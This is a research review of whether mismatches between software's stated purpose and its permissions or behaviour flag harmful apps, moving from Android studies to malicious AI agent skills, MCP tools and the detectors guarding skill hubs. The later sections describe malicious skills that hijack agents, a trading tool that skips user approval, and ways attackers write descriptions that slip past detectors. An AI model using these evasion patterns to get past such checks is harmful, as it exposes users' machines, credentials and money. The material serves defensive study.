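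Some of these errors are honest. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) found that developers sometimes requested extra permissions because they were confused about what a permission covered or what a third-party library required. A library is ready-made code that a developer adds to an app, often to show advertisements or count users. A developer who doesn't know why a library requests the phone's location can't give a true reason for it. Agent developers who install other people's tools could easily have the same problem.

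App stores can reject empty reasons. In a talk for developers, Apple gives examples of reasons its reviewers would reject and explains how to write clear, specific ones. Such checks improve the wording, but finding out whether a reason is true still requires watching where the data goes, as Lin and colleagues did.

### Expectations that change

People's expectations of their phones have shifted over the years. In *From Neglect to Resignation*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed smartphone users in China in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023. Of the 31 participants, 25 completed the final round.

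At first, participants granted permissions because they assumed that an app asking for contacts or photos needed them to work. They became warier when they noticed advertisements and recommendations that reflected what they had done elsewhere. Some kept separate accounts or tried to confuse the tracking. By the last interviews, many felt resigned because they thought that AI systems could work out who they were and how they lived from ordinary traces, and that refusing one permission would make little difference.

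Users also reinterpreted their earlier decisions. A permission that had once seemed necessary for a single task now seemed to contribute to a profile of them. Their account of its purpose had changed, though the app's access might have stayed the same.

The study is small and covers one country during a period when a few very large apps came to handle messaging, payments and much else. Even so, it shows a serious weakness in using surprise as a test. Resigned users are no longer surprised by tracking because they expect it. A reviewer who measured only surprise would therefore count fewer mismatches, even if apps collected as much data as before. Contextual integrity handles this better when the reviewer applies norms instead of expectations, because people can be resigned to tracking and still object to it.

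### Surprise and danger

Lin and colleagues used their measurements to design a new permission screen. It showed the purpose of each access and the share of other people it had surprised, with a warning sign when that share exceeded half. They tested the screen on five apps, including Toss It, a game about throwing paper into a bin that used the player's location for targeted advertising. When people explained whether they would recommend the game, 4 of 20 mentioned privacy with Android's ordinary screen and 13 did with the new one. People also understood the new screen better, with average accuracy on questions about the game's access rising from 61% to 88%.

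The warning works well as a way of asking for consent, because someone who learns that a paper-throwing game tracks their location can decide whether they mind. But it shows what other users believed, and those beliefs are only loosely connected to what the access could do to them.

A test based on user surprise would miss the danger in an assistant that reads and answers email, because its user expects it to do both. It might also flag an agent that creates an empty file before writing a summary, which is puzzling but harmless.

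Approval has the same limits when an agent requests wider permissions partway through a task. If the agent's reason for sending a message is "to complete your request", the user learns about as little as when an app's reason for needing a location is "for app functionality". A more specific explanation would be better, but an attacker who has taken control of the agent may be able to write one. Elbitar and colleagues found that 37% of people credited a developer's words to the operating system, so users might also trust a reason from a tool's maker as if it came from the company that runs the agent. They recommend labelling each reason with the name of the app it comes from, and a similar label would suit agents.

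Users can tell a reviewer what access they would accept, but they are a poor source on what access software needs. The developer may know what it needs but has an interest in the answer. Neither account can replace checking what the software does with its access. The phone studies can't provide recall or a false-positive rate for detecting harmful apps, because they recorded whether people expected an access, felt comfortable with it or allowed it, but didn't establish which apps were harmful. Measuring those rates requires a collection of apps already known to be malicious or harmless, which researchers have used to test automated comparisons of apps' descriptions with their permissions.

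## Whether unexplained permissions mark harmful apps

Between 2012 and 2014, researchers built the first large automatic tests of mismatch, using Android apps. Every app in Google's store had a public description and a list of the permissions it requested, so a program could compare the two for thousands of apps at a time.

Some of these programs checked whether an app's description explained a permission, while others tried to find malware. These are different tasks, since a weather app may read the contact list for a harmless reason that its developer never mentioned.

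### Finding the sentence that explains a permission

Pandita, Xiao and colleagues (2013), in *WHYPER*, described a program that looks through an app's description for a sentence explaining a given permission. It works in three steps:

1. For each permission, the researchers used Android's programming documents to list what the permission protects and what an app can do with it. The list for contacts includes email addresses, phone numbers and birthdays, along with actions such as sending an email.
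2. WHYPER analyses the grammar of each sentence in the description to work out which action applies to which thing.
3. It looks for a listed item paired with a listed action, allowing for synonyms.

One app's description said users could share a yoga exercise with friends by email. The sentence doesn't contain the word "contacts", but WHYPER finds "email" on its list of terms related to contacts and matches "share" with "send". It can also ignore a sentence such as "contact me at this address", which a simple keyword search would wrongly match.

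The researchers tested WHYPER on 581 popular apps that requested access to contacts, the calendar or the microphone. They had labelled all 9,953 sentences in the app descriptions by hand. WHYPER found explanatory sentences with average precision of 82.8% and average recall of 81.5%. It wrongly classified "You can now turn recordings into ringtones" as a reason to record audio. It also missed a candle app's instruction to blow into the microphone to put out the flame.

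WHYPER's precision and recall measure how well it finds sentences that explain a permission, so its errors have the opposite effect from a malware detector's. A false positive makes an unexplained permission look explained, so the user gets no warning, while a false negative raises a false alarm about a permission the developer did explain.

*AutoCog* (2014) replaced the lists with machine learning, using existing descriptions to learn which phrases tend to go with each permission. In their patent application, *System And Method For Determining Description-to-permission Fidelity In Mobile Applications*, Chen, Qu and Rastogi (2015) call a permission "questionable" if nothing in the description relates to it closely enough. AutoCog covered eleven permissions, with an average precision of 92.6% and an average recall of 92.0%.

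These results are good for reading descriptions, but they don't measure harm because neither test compared malicious apps with harmless ones. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that developers can lie and that WHYPER doesn't try to detect lies. They expected that an odd claim would look out of place to users and that a false one would give the store grounds to remove the app.

### Harmless excess and rare permissions

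Many harmless apps request permissions they don't need. *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2011 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, and three later studies, for the finding that almost 30% of Android apps requested more permissions than they used. Since most apps are harmless, a test that flagged every app with unused permissions would have a false-positive rate of nearly 30%.

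That figure comes from comparing apps' permissions with their code, not with their purpose. A flashlight app that sends the user's location to an advertiser uses its location permission, so it wouldn't count towards the 30%, even though a flashlight doesn't need the user's location. The share of harmless apps with a permission their purpose doesn't require may therefore be higher than 30%.

One way to reduce the false alarms is to flag only unusual permissions. Sarma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Android permissions*, proposed judging an app by its permissions, its store category and the permissions that other apps request. In the same year, Hao Peng and colleagues proposed scoring an app by how improbable its set of permissions was under a statistical model of other apps. *Generating Summary Risk Scores for Mobile Applications*, a later paper by Gates, Li and colleagues, including Peng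 and Sarma, criticises Android's permission warnings for presenting each app in isolation.

Ranking apps by the rarity of their permissions can give the opposite result from counting their risky permissions. Suppose a map app requests location, storage and camera access, while a wallpaper app requests only the ability to send text messages. The map app is riskier by count, three to one, but the wallpaper app is riskier by rarity because few apps send texts. A messaging app would also be rated risky if it were compared with every app in the store, but not if it were compared only with other messaging apps.

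Other scores use known malware. *Quantitative Security Risk Assessment of Android Permissions and Apps* (2013) based its score on the permission patterns of 27,274 harmless apps and 1,260 malicious ones. This approach can show which permissions attackers favour, but it depends on future malware resembling past malware. A rarity score avoids that problem because it is based only on what ordinary apps do.

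### CHABADA's five steps

Gorla and colleagues combined rarity with the app's description in a program called CHABADA. They wanted to find malware without using any known malware patterns. The program works in five steps:

1. It starts with a collection of apps that are presumably harmless. The researchers used 22,521 free apps from Google's store.
2. It finds the topics of their descriptions with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together. One of the 30 topics included "map", "gps" and "travel". Each description receives a probability for each topic.
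3. It groups apps with similar mixtures of topics, using a standard method called k-means. This produced 32 clusters, such as "navigation and travel" and "music".
4. It lists the sensitive functions of the operating system that each app's code calls, such as the one that returns the phone's number. A function counts only if the app also requests the matching permission.
5. Within each cluster, a one-class support vector machine learns which functions the apps normally use. This is a method that learns the pattern of a single class, here ordinary apps, and measures how far any other item departs from it. The apps that depart furthest are the outliers.

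An app called London Restaurants ended up in the navigation and travel cluster. Other apps there also used location and the internet, but they seldom read the phone number, the device ID or the user's list of accounts. London Restaurants read all three and sent the information to an advertising service that its description never mentioned.

In the formula for excess, E = C − N(P), CHABADA estimates what a purpose needs, N(P), from what similar apps do. This "usual practice" reading of "needs" works badly where bad practice is common. For example, two poker games became outliers because they did not collect sensitive information, while many other apps in their cluster collected it for advertisers.

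One of the researchers examined the five most unusual apps in each cluster, 160 in all. Of these, 42 (26%) were malicious, and 20 (13%) did things that their descriptions didn't explain but that weren't clearly against the user's interests. The other 98 (61%) were harmless. The music service SoundCloud, for example, was an outlier because it records audio, but its description explained this.

Most of the hidden behaviour came from advertising libraries that collected personal data. Gorla and colleagues counted apps with these libraries as malicious when their descriptions didn't disclose the collection. This makes the lack of explanation part of the definition of malicious, so the 26% figure partly reflects that definition.

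### Comparing apps with and without their descriptions

A second experiment avoided this problem by using apps that other researchers had already identified as malware. Gorla and colleagues trained CHABADA on 90% of the harmless apps, then tested it on the remaining 10% and 172 malicious ones. They ran three versions of the experiment, which differed in the apps that each new app was compared with.

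| Compared with | Malware flagged | Harmless apps flagged | Precision in this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps with similar descriptions | 56% | 16% | 21% |
| Apps in the same store category | 47% | 16% | 19% |
| All apps together | 24% | 15% | 11% |

Comparing each app with others of its kind more than doubled recall, with almost no change in false alarms. This is the best early evidence that knowing an app's purpose helps to find harmful apps. The version that compared all apps together was only a little better than chance, since a program that flagged 15% of apps at random would catch about 15% of the malware.

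However, the comparison doesn't cleanly test purpose against scope. The version without clusters still received the words of each description, mixed in with the list of sensitive functions. These words may have made unusual functions harder to detect, so the poor result may partly reflect poor use of the description. This version also looked for unusual apps rather than dangerous ones. A true scope test would flag apps that use functions or combinations from a list of dangerous ones, or at least count risky permissions, and Gorla and colleagues didn't try either.

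Store categories provided 23 of the 32 percentage points that the description clusters gained. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing an app's general type, which doesn't require a detailed statement of its purpose.

Even the best version would be a poor filter for a whole store. Malware made up about 7% of the apps in the test. If only 100 of a store's 10,000 apps were malicious, the filter would, at the same rates, catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag nearly 1,600 harmless apps, so fewer than 4 in 100 flags would be correct. Gorla and colleagues suggest using CHABADA alongside ordinary malware detectors, to catch new attacks that don't match known patterns.

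#### The improved version

Kuznetsov, Gorla and colleagues (2014), in *Mining Android Apps for Anomalies*, raised recall on the same malware to 74% and lowered the false-positive rate to 11%. They gave more weight to functions that few apps in a cluster use. For a cluster of N apps, of which n use a function, the weight is:

W = log(N / n)

A function that every app uses has a weight of zero. Sending texts is rare among sports apps, so it has a high weight, and it helped make the official app of the New York Jets football team an outlier.

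The larger change was to remove unusual apps from the harmless collection before training. This gives the program a clearer standard for what is normal, but the researchers also removed those apps from the test. Unusual harmless apps are the most likely to cause false alarms, so the 11% rate applies only to the more typical ones. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe the removed apps as a "grey area", suspicious but not clearly malicious. With the new weights but without this filtering, the program caught 61% of the malware and flagged about 16% of the harmless apps, a much smaller improvement on the original.

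### Business apps on Microsoft 365

Later researchers added privacy policies and more detailed code analysis to such comparisons, and the approach spread beyond phones. In August 2026, *Lost in Permissions*, by Longo, Verna and colleagues, applied it to apps that connect to Microsoft 365, the office software that many organisations use. These apps can have much more access than a phone app, because some permissions cover every mailbox, file or chat in an organisation.

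The researchers found more than 8,000 apps but could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. They sorted these into 24 topics and ran three anomaly detectors within each topic. All three flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%. When the researchers ignored topics, the detectors flagged far fewer apps, mostly those with extremely long lists of permissions, so without a purpose to compare against, the method worked much like simply counting permissions.

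To show which permissions made an app unusual, Longo and colleagues calculated a surprise score. Let N be the number of apps in the topic and p the share of them that request a permission. If the app requests that permission, its score is:

S = −log(p) / log(N)

In a topic of 50 apps, a permission scores 1 if only one app requests it and about 0.41 if 10 do. A similar formula, with 1 − p in place of p, applies when an app lacks a permission that most others have.

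The researchers then gave GPT-5.2 the descriptions and permissions of the most and least unusual apps in each topic, and asked whether the permissions were coherent with the description and whether they were risky. It labelled most of the least unusual apps "Coherent, Safe" and most of the highly unusual ones "Coherent, Risky".

Apps with the second label usually had a plausible reason for the permission, but the permission covered too much. The mind-mapping app Mindomo, for example, needs to save files, but its permission extends to every file in the organisation. GPT-5.2 usually gave the label "Incoherent, Risky" only to more obvious cases, such as the project-management app monday.com, which could change how everyone in the organisation signs in. A reviewer who checked only whether the description explained file access would approve Mindomo, so the reviewer would also need to check the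 permission's scope by asking whose files the app needs.

Anomaly detection made errors in both directions:

- It flagged some apps for using unusually narrow permissions. Brochesia, which helps on-site workers solve technical problems, could manage only the teams that installed it. This is good practice, but few apps do it.
- It missed HubSpot and Applauz, which describe themselves as notification tools but can read Teams conversations. Other notification apps often request the same access, so it didn't look unusual. GPT-5.2 noticed the mismatch because it compared the permissions with the description instead of with other apps.

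Longo and colleagues also inspected eight flagged apps by hand and reported that six had permissions that were excessive or hard to justify. Their notes on the individual apps support that judgment for only four. Of the other four, one had too few permissions, two used suitably narrow ones, and one had broad permissions that suited its purpose.

None of the apps had a label for actual malice, so the study can't measure how well either method finds harmful ones. It does show that unusual permissions tend to be ones a language model rates as risky, which is useful to an administrator deciding which apps to examine first.

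### Mismatch in MARD

*MARD* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, April 2026) tested language models on known malware. MARD first reads an app's manifest, a configuration file that lists the app's components and permissions. A language model infers what the app is meant to do and looks for permissions that don't fit, such as permission to read text messages in a simple utility. A second stage traces suspicious functions through the code to find what triggers them and where the data goes. A final model gives a verdict.

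The researchers also ran a version without the code tracing, in which GPT-5.2 judged apps from the manifest findings alone. The paper reports recall and precision, and the false-positive rates below are calculated from its percentages, which are consistent with tests of only 124 and 158 apps.

| Malware collection | Evidence | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICMalDroid 2020 | Manifest only | 100% | 71.8% | 27% |
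| CICMalDroid 2020 | Manifest and code | 100% | 82.3% | 15% |
| CIC-AndMal2017 | Manifest only | 93.8% | 81.5% | 22% |
| CIC-AndMal2017 | Manifest and code | 96.3% | 85.6% | 17% |

Looking for mismatches in the manifest caught nearly all the malware but also flagged about a quarter of the harmless apps. Checking the code removed some of those false alarms without reducing recall. This supports using mismatch as a first screen, followed by a closer look at whatever it flags.

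The experiment doesn't show how much the mismatch contributed, because Zeng and colleagues removed the code check but never the mismatch check. GPT-5.2 may have reacted to dangerous permissions regardless of the app's purpose, in which case its high recall would be evidence for the scope test. A fairer comparison would give the model the same permissions with the purpose hidden or replaced by another app's. If recall and false alarms stayed the same, the purpose would have added nothing.

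### Old malware and convenient descriptions

All this malware is several years old. Gorla and colleagues' collection predates 2014, when typical Android malware sent texts to expensive numbers or copied personal data. Such behaviour stands out in a wallpaper app. Ordinary apps have changed too. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* (2025) argues that researchers need fresh data because the permission system and the ways apps use it keep changing.

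A method that learns what malware looks like can become outdated quickly. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the older detector DroidEvolver caught 78% of the malware from 2018 but only 8% from 2021. The full MARD system caught between 82% and 89% in every year from 2017 to 2021. This is encouraging for methods that reason about what an app is for, but the language models came out years after the malware, so they may have learned about some of it in training. The researchers also counted an app as malicious only if more than ten antivirus programs flagged it, and as harmless only if none did, which left out the hardest cases.

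The 56% recall in the CHABADA experiment also applies to only one kind of malware. The malware samples came without descriptions, but many were altered copies of legitimate apps, so Gorla and colleagues gave them the descriptions of the originals. Only 172 of more than 1,200 samples had a suitable match. An attacker who adds a function that sends text messages to somebody else's game creates the kind of mismatch that CHABADA is designed to detect. Attackers who write their own descriptions could probably evade the test more often.

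Malware authors can make an app's permissions appear justified. *Towards Automatic Generation of Security-Centric Descriptions for Android Apps* (2015) warns that they can deliberately write misleading descriptions. They can also choose a cover story that needs the right permissions. Pandita and colleagues give the example of a voice-notes app that secretly eavesdrops. Recording voice notes requires the microphone, so the app's description explains the permission, and similar apps request it too.

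A few words can also change which apps CHABADA uses for comparison. It put a game called Romanian Racing in the language-learning cluster mainly because the game's short description mentioned support for several languages. According to Gorla and colleagues, if London Restaurants had described its data collection openly, it would have been placed in the advertising cluster and would no longer have been an outlier. Users would have been better informed, but the app would have sent the same data to the same company. A scope test would treat both versions of the app alike, because both can read the phone's number and send it over the internet. It would also flag the many harmless apps that can do the same.

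## Whether mismatch finds malicious agent skills and tools

Public collections of agent skills allow a more current test than old Android malware does. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026, about three months after skills first appeared in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They searched the code and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns and ran the remaining 4,287 candidates in isolated containers planted with fake keys. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously, and two researchers who reviewed each one by hand confirmed 157 as malicious. One was presented as a calculator but gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine.

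The researchers also compared each malicious skill's documentation with what the skill did when it ran. In 115 of the 157 (73%), they found behaviour that a reader could not have inferred from the documentation. A perfect check for undisclosed behaviour would therefore have caught about three-quarters of these skills. That share may be slightly high, because the researchers had used the same comparison to help decide which skills were malicious.

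Excessive permissions were a much weaker sign. Only 4 of the 632 security problems that Liu and colleagues labelled in the malicious skills were requests for permissions beyond the stated function. Most skills don't need to request them, because an installed skill typically runs with all the user's privileges. The mismatch that exposes these skills is mostly between their description and their behaviour.

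### Six detectors on 1,477 skills

In November 2026, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* measured how well six automatic detectors find such skills. Four run on public skill hubs: the ClawHub registry's moderation engine (ClawHub-Mod), Cisco's skill-scanner, NVIDIA's skillspector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. The other two, skillscan-security and skill-vetter, come from independent developers, and no hub in the study uses them. For the detectors that need a language model, the researchers tried Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4.

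The paper's tables list 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, 1,477 in total, although its abstract mentions 1,147. Each detector's results also add up to 1,477. Of the malicious skills, 243 came from public registries, and other researchers had constructed the rest as test cases. The test left out registry skills that were merely risky or had unclear intent, so it was easier than screening a real marketplace.

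The table shows each detector with the model that gave it the highest F1, followed by the versions that use only fixed rules.

| Detector | Method | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 0.943 |
| skill-scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 0.919 |
| skillspector | Rules and GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 0.902 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 0.898 |
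| skillscan-security | Rules only | 85.1% | 50.4% | 0.771 |
| skillspector | Rules only | 52.0% | 17.3% | 0.636 |
| skill-scanner | Rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% | 0.501 |
| ClawHub-Mod | Rules only | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.139 |

The best detector, skill-vetter, is itself an agent skill. It guides a coding agent through reading every file and running several checks. The agent looks for warning signs such as access to credentials, and applies the purpose test by judging whether the permissions a skill requests fit its stated purpose.

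The tool closest to a scope test is skillscan-security, whose rules cover dangerous combinations such as reading secrets and communicating over the network. It caught 85% of the malicious skills but also flagged half of the harmless ones.

So many false alarms are unsurprising, because ordinary skills often have powerful capabilities. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. About seven in ten had at least one elevated capability, such as running shell commands or using credentials, but only about one in twenty received a verdict of suspected or likely malice. Even if all those verdicts were correct, a test that flagged every skill with an elevated capability would be right in at most about one in 14 cases.

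### Language models against fixed rules

These results don't cleanly test judging by purpose against judging by scope, because the detectors that consider purpose also use language models, which can understand written instructions that fixed rules miss. In one of the seven datasets, the attacks consist of ordinary prose. Skill-scanner's rules caught 7.5% of them, and adding Qwen3.6 raised that to 96.8%. According to the researchers, skill-scanner prompts the model for security findings with a category and a severity, so little of the gain may come from any comparison with purpose.

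Other detectors compare a skill's description with its behaviour and do worse than skill-vetter. AI-Infra-Guard makes the comparison while auditing the code, and skillspector makes it in a separate call to the language model. With Qwen3.6, the model that skill-vetter did best with, AI-Infra-Guard had a recall of 87.5% and a false-positive rate of 13.6%, while skillspector had a recall of 68.7% and a false-positive rate of 7.0%.

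The results also depended heavily on the model. Given the same instructions about purpose, skill-vetter flagged 30.8% of the harmless skills with GPT-5.4, about five times as many as with Qwen3.6, but its recall was less than two percentage points higher.

Neither the hub study nor the MARD experiment on Android malware tested the same model on the same evidence without the question about purpose. The hub study's error analysis still gives some idea of when asking about purpose helps.

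### What caused the false alarms

The researchers examined up to three findings for each harmless skill that a detector had wrongly flagged, 2,790 in all. The largest group, 36%, concerned ordinary access to credentials, settings or local data. For example, a detector blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because it sent its API key, a kind of password for software, to the service that had issued the key.

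The purpose test should prevent this kind of false alarm, because a phone-call skill has to log in to its phone service. Yet skill-vetter produced 297 of the 1,016 findings in this group, more than any other detector. Telling a model to consider purpose evidently doesn't guarantee that it will recognise a normal login.

A further 12% of the findings were alleged mismatches between a skill's declared scope and its behaviour. Two-thirds of these came from the version of skillspector that uses a language model.

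- In 43% of them, the mismatch was real but harmless. Some descriptions exaggerated what the skill could do, and some skills had broader permissions than they needed.
- In 39%, the alleged mismatch was wrong or poorly supported. Skill-scanner reported one skill's shell access as undeclared because the skill had declared it in a slightly different format.
- The remaining 18% concerned undeclared permissions.

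Missing declarations are normal. Of the 6,061 skills whose declarations Pandey and colleagues could read, only 770 listed any tools, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do. The list lets the agent use the named tools without asking the user, but it doesn't restrict the skill to them, so a skill still works if its author leaves the list empty. A detector that treated every undeclared capability as suspicious would flag a large part of the marketplace.

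Detectors therefore made about three times as many mistaken findings by flagging sensitive operations that had an ordinary explanation as they did by alleging a mismatch. The ratio partly reflects the choice of detectors, since few look for mismatches as a separate step. Still, it suggests that purpose is a more reliable reason to clear a skill than to condemn one.

In most of their misses, detectors that used language models found the malicious behaviour but judged it too minor to block or dismissed it altogether. Across its three models, skill-vetter did this in 151 of its 177 misses. Accepting a false but plausible purpose seems to have caused fewer misses. AI-Infra-Guard dismissed the behaviour as intended or harmless in only 20 of its 412 misses.

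### Instructions that treat mismatch as weak evidence

The researchers used this analysis to write two additions to skill-vetter's instructions. The first tells the model not to dismiss an attack it has found. The second lists harmless explanations for suspicious findings, such as logging in to the skill's own service, and says that incomplete descriptions, broad permissions and unexpected capabilities "alone do not justify rejection". To reject a skill, the model must identify harmful behaviour that goes beyond the intended task.

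The revised instructions use purpose mainly to explain sensitive behaviour, and no longer treat a mismatch as sufficient evidence of malice. The researchers tested them on skills from three benchmarks with three language models, running each combination three times. Average F1 rose in eight of the nine combinations. On 300 skills from MalSkillBench, half of them harmless, GPT-5.4's average number of false alarms fell from 66 to 9, and the average number of malicious skills it missed fell from 11 to 6.

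This is good evidence that a detector can give mismatch less weight without missing more attacks. But the researchers added both sets of instructions at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the advice about purpose from that of the advice about dismissing attacks.

The exception was Qwen3.6 on SkillSafetyBench, a benchmark that the researchers had not used in their error analysis. The original skill-vetter missed 109 of the benchmark's 154 malicious skills on average, or 71%, and the revised version missed 114. With the same model, the original had missed only 7% in the main test, so a marketplace can't count on 93% recall against unfamiliar attacks.

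### SKILLLITE's expected capabilities

*SKILLLITE* comes closer to isolating the purpose test, because its researchers removed that step and measured the result. The system can run on an organisation's own computers and works in four steps:

1. Fixed programs search the whole skill for sensitive behaviour, such as running commands, contacting outside servers or concealing code.
2. A language model reads the skill's main instruction file and writes down a pair (g, C_exp). Here g is the declared goal, and C_exp is the set of capabilities that such a goal would reasonably require.
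3. The system attaches each piece of evidence to the surrounding code or text and combines it with the expected capabilities.
4. The language model decides whether the skill is malicious. It considers whether the goal requires each behaviour, whether there is a harmless explanation, and whether several behaviours together form an attack.

C_exp is a language model's estimate of N(P) in the formula for excess. For example, C_exp would include running commands and using the network for a skill that deploys software, but not for one that processes documents.

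The researchers removed one component at a time and tested each version on SkillTrustBench, which contains 2,863 malicious and 1,643 harmless skills. They also gave the same small model, Gemma4 E4B, the raw skills and asked it directly for a verdict.

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.1% | 5.0% | 0.966 |
| Without the purpose step | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.451 |
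| Without the search for sensitive behaviour | 32.6% | 3.4% | 0.485 |
| Model alone | 64.0% | 16.3% | 0.739 |

Taken at face value, the second row is very strong evidence for the purpose test. Recall fell by 67 percentage points when the researchers removed the purpose step, whereas grouping Android apps by their descriptions raised recall by only 32 points in the CHABADA experiment. The result is also surprising because supporters of the purpose test mostly expect it to reduce false alarms. In this system, it mainly helped the model find attacks, and false alarms were slightly more common with it.

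The last row casts doubt on the size of the effect. The model alone also had no list of expected capabilities, yet it caught 64% of the malicious skills. If the missing list were the whole explanation, the version without the purpose step should have done at least as well, because it also had the evidence from the search. It did much worse, perhaps because the final step relies on the list and the model became too cautious without it. The experiment shows that this system needs the purpose step, but it probably overstates how much purpose would add to another system.

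The results were weaker on malicious skills from real registries. On the 157 that Liu and colleagues confirmed and 299 harmless ones, *SKILLLITE* had a recall of 73.7% and a false-positive rate of 4.8%. Most of its errors were misses, and *SKILLLITE* attributes them to behaviour that can seem consistent with the skill's stated purpose, which is where the purpose test is weakest.

Breaking the judgement into steps seems to help a small model. With Gemma4 E4B, skill-vetter flagged 51% of the harmless skills in MalSkillBench, while *SKILLLITE* flagged 5%. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because the researchers counted even a warning from skill-vetter as a flag, whereas the hub study counted only a recommendation not to install.

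### Watching what a skill does

A detector can compare a skill's purpose with its behaviour only if it has good evidence of the behaviour. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, November 2026) varied that evidence, kept the rest of the detector the same, and tested the detector on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. In every version, a language model judged the findings in the context of the skill's stated purpose.

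The static evidence consisted of matches with about 59,000 rules for suspicious code. For the dynamic evidence, an agent tried each skill in an isolated container, blocked anything dangerous, and recorded what the skill did and what it had been about to do.

| Evidence given to the model | Recall | False alarms, out of 60 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents only | 68% | 21 | 0.70 |
| Contents and static evidence | 35% | 3 | 0.50 |
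| Contents and dynamic evidence | 79% | 5 | 0.85 |
| Contents and both | 85% | 5 | 0.89 |

Giving the model a record of the skill running made the largest difference, raising recall and cutting false alarms from 21 to 5. Adding matches from static rules without such a record to compare them with made the model much more reluctant to flag anything. Every version of the detector had the same instruction to consider purpose, but F1 still ranged from 0.50 to 0.89. The experiment doesn't show how well the detector would have done without that instruction.

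Truong-Le and colleagues also tested existing scanners on the same skills. Using only its rules, Cisco's scanner caught 73 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. With a small language model, Qwen3 8B, it caught 68 and flagged 40. In the hub study, the same scanner flagged only 17.8% of harmless skills, using a larger model and a different rule for what counts as a flag. A scanner's published error rates therefore don't reliably predict how it will perform with other settings.

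One of the full detector's five false alarms was a skill for looking up research. Its instructions included the software maker's normal installation command, and the skill used a key to log in to an online service. The detector described the installation command as harmless in one finding but treated it as evidence of an attack in another. It still classified the skill as malware, with a score of 92 out of 100.

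The study was small, and the researchers tested each skill in the container only once. They drew their test set from a collection in which two-thirds of the skills counted as harmless came from a public list that nobody had checked for security, so some of those skills may have been harmful.

### Tools that don't match their descriptions

Tools offered through MCP make mismatch easier to study on its own, because an agent chooses a tool by its description and can't see the code. In June 2026, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often the two disagree. They treat a tool T as inconsistent if:

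Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

Φ_claim is what the description says the tool does, and Φ_act is what the code does. Ψ_claim is the side effects the description discloses, and Ψ_act is the side effects the code produces. A difference in function counts as a mismatch whether the code does more or less than the description says, but a difference in side effects counts only if the code has a side effect the description leaves out.

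The researchers distinguish seven types, which they illustrate with a tool for finding files.

| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the file |
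| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Heavy use of resources | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first |
| Undisclosed change | Search local files by name | Changes the folder's permissions first |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Also uploads the search term |

The program DCIChecker collects the tool's main function, the functions it calls and any sensitive operations. It then asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and code are consistent and, in a separate prompt, whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, even about the type of mismatch, DCIChecker gives the model both sets of reasons in a third prompt and asks it to decide.

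The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On 400 hand-labelled pairs of descriptions and code, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistencies. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of its flags were wrong. The full procedure had a precision of 96% and a recall of 97%. Any detector that asks a language model about mismatch may have a similar bias, either toward missing mismatches or toward flagging too many.

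The 97% recall is probably too high for the whole collection. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 pairs, although it flags only about one tool in nine overall. The researchers found 5 inconsistent pairs among the 200 it had cleared. If the same rates apply to all the tools it checked, its recall is closer to 83%, though 5 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

#### How many mismatches suggest malice

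DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools whose descriptions were inconsistent with their code. Shi and colleagues report this as 9.93% of the 19,200 tools they extracted, but 2,170 of those had no description to compare with the code. Among the 17,030 tools with descriptions, the rate was 11.2%. Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35%) had at least one flagged tool.

Very few of these cases suggest malice. The researchers confirmed no malicious tools and avoided attributing bad intent to any developer. Three-quarters of the mismatches concerned a tool's function. The most common type, at 35% of the total, was a description that promised more than the code could do, which means the tool had too little capability for its stated purpose rather than too much. The other quarter involved undisclosed side effects, including unnecessary temporary files and leaks of private data.

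The pattern across servers also suggests carelessness. Just 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools, and mismatches on the same server tended to be of the same type. Developers who copy a template or let their documentation go out of date would produce this pattern.

Mismatches can still be dangerous when nobody intends harm. According to its description, one tool required the user to approve each order on a financial exchange, but its code submitted orders immediately. An agent that relied on the description could spend a user's money without permission. Checking MCP tools for mismatches is therefore worthwhile as a test of reliability, even though a flag is poor evidence of an attack.

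### From a test set to a marketplace

Malicious skills made up 60% of the hub study's test set, but they are far rarer in most marketplaces. If π is the share of skills that are malicious, R is the detector's recall and F is its false-positive rate, then:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In the collection that Liu and colleagues examined, π was 157 out of 98,380, or 0.16%. With the best rates from the hub study, a detector that screened the whole collection would produce:

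- 157 × 0.930 ≈ 146 correct flags;
- 98,223 × 0.063 ≈ 6,200 false flags.

Precision would be 146 / (146 + 6,200), or about 2.3%, compared with 95.7% in the test. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 6.3% to about 0.15%.

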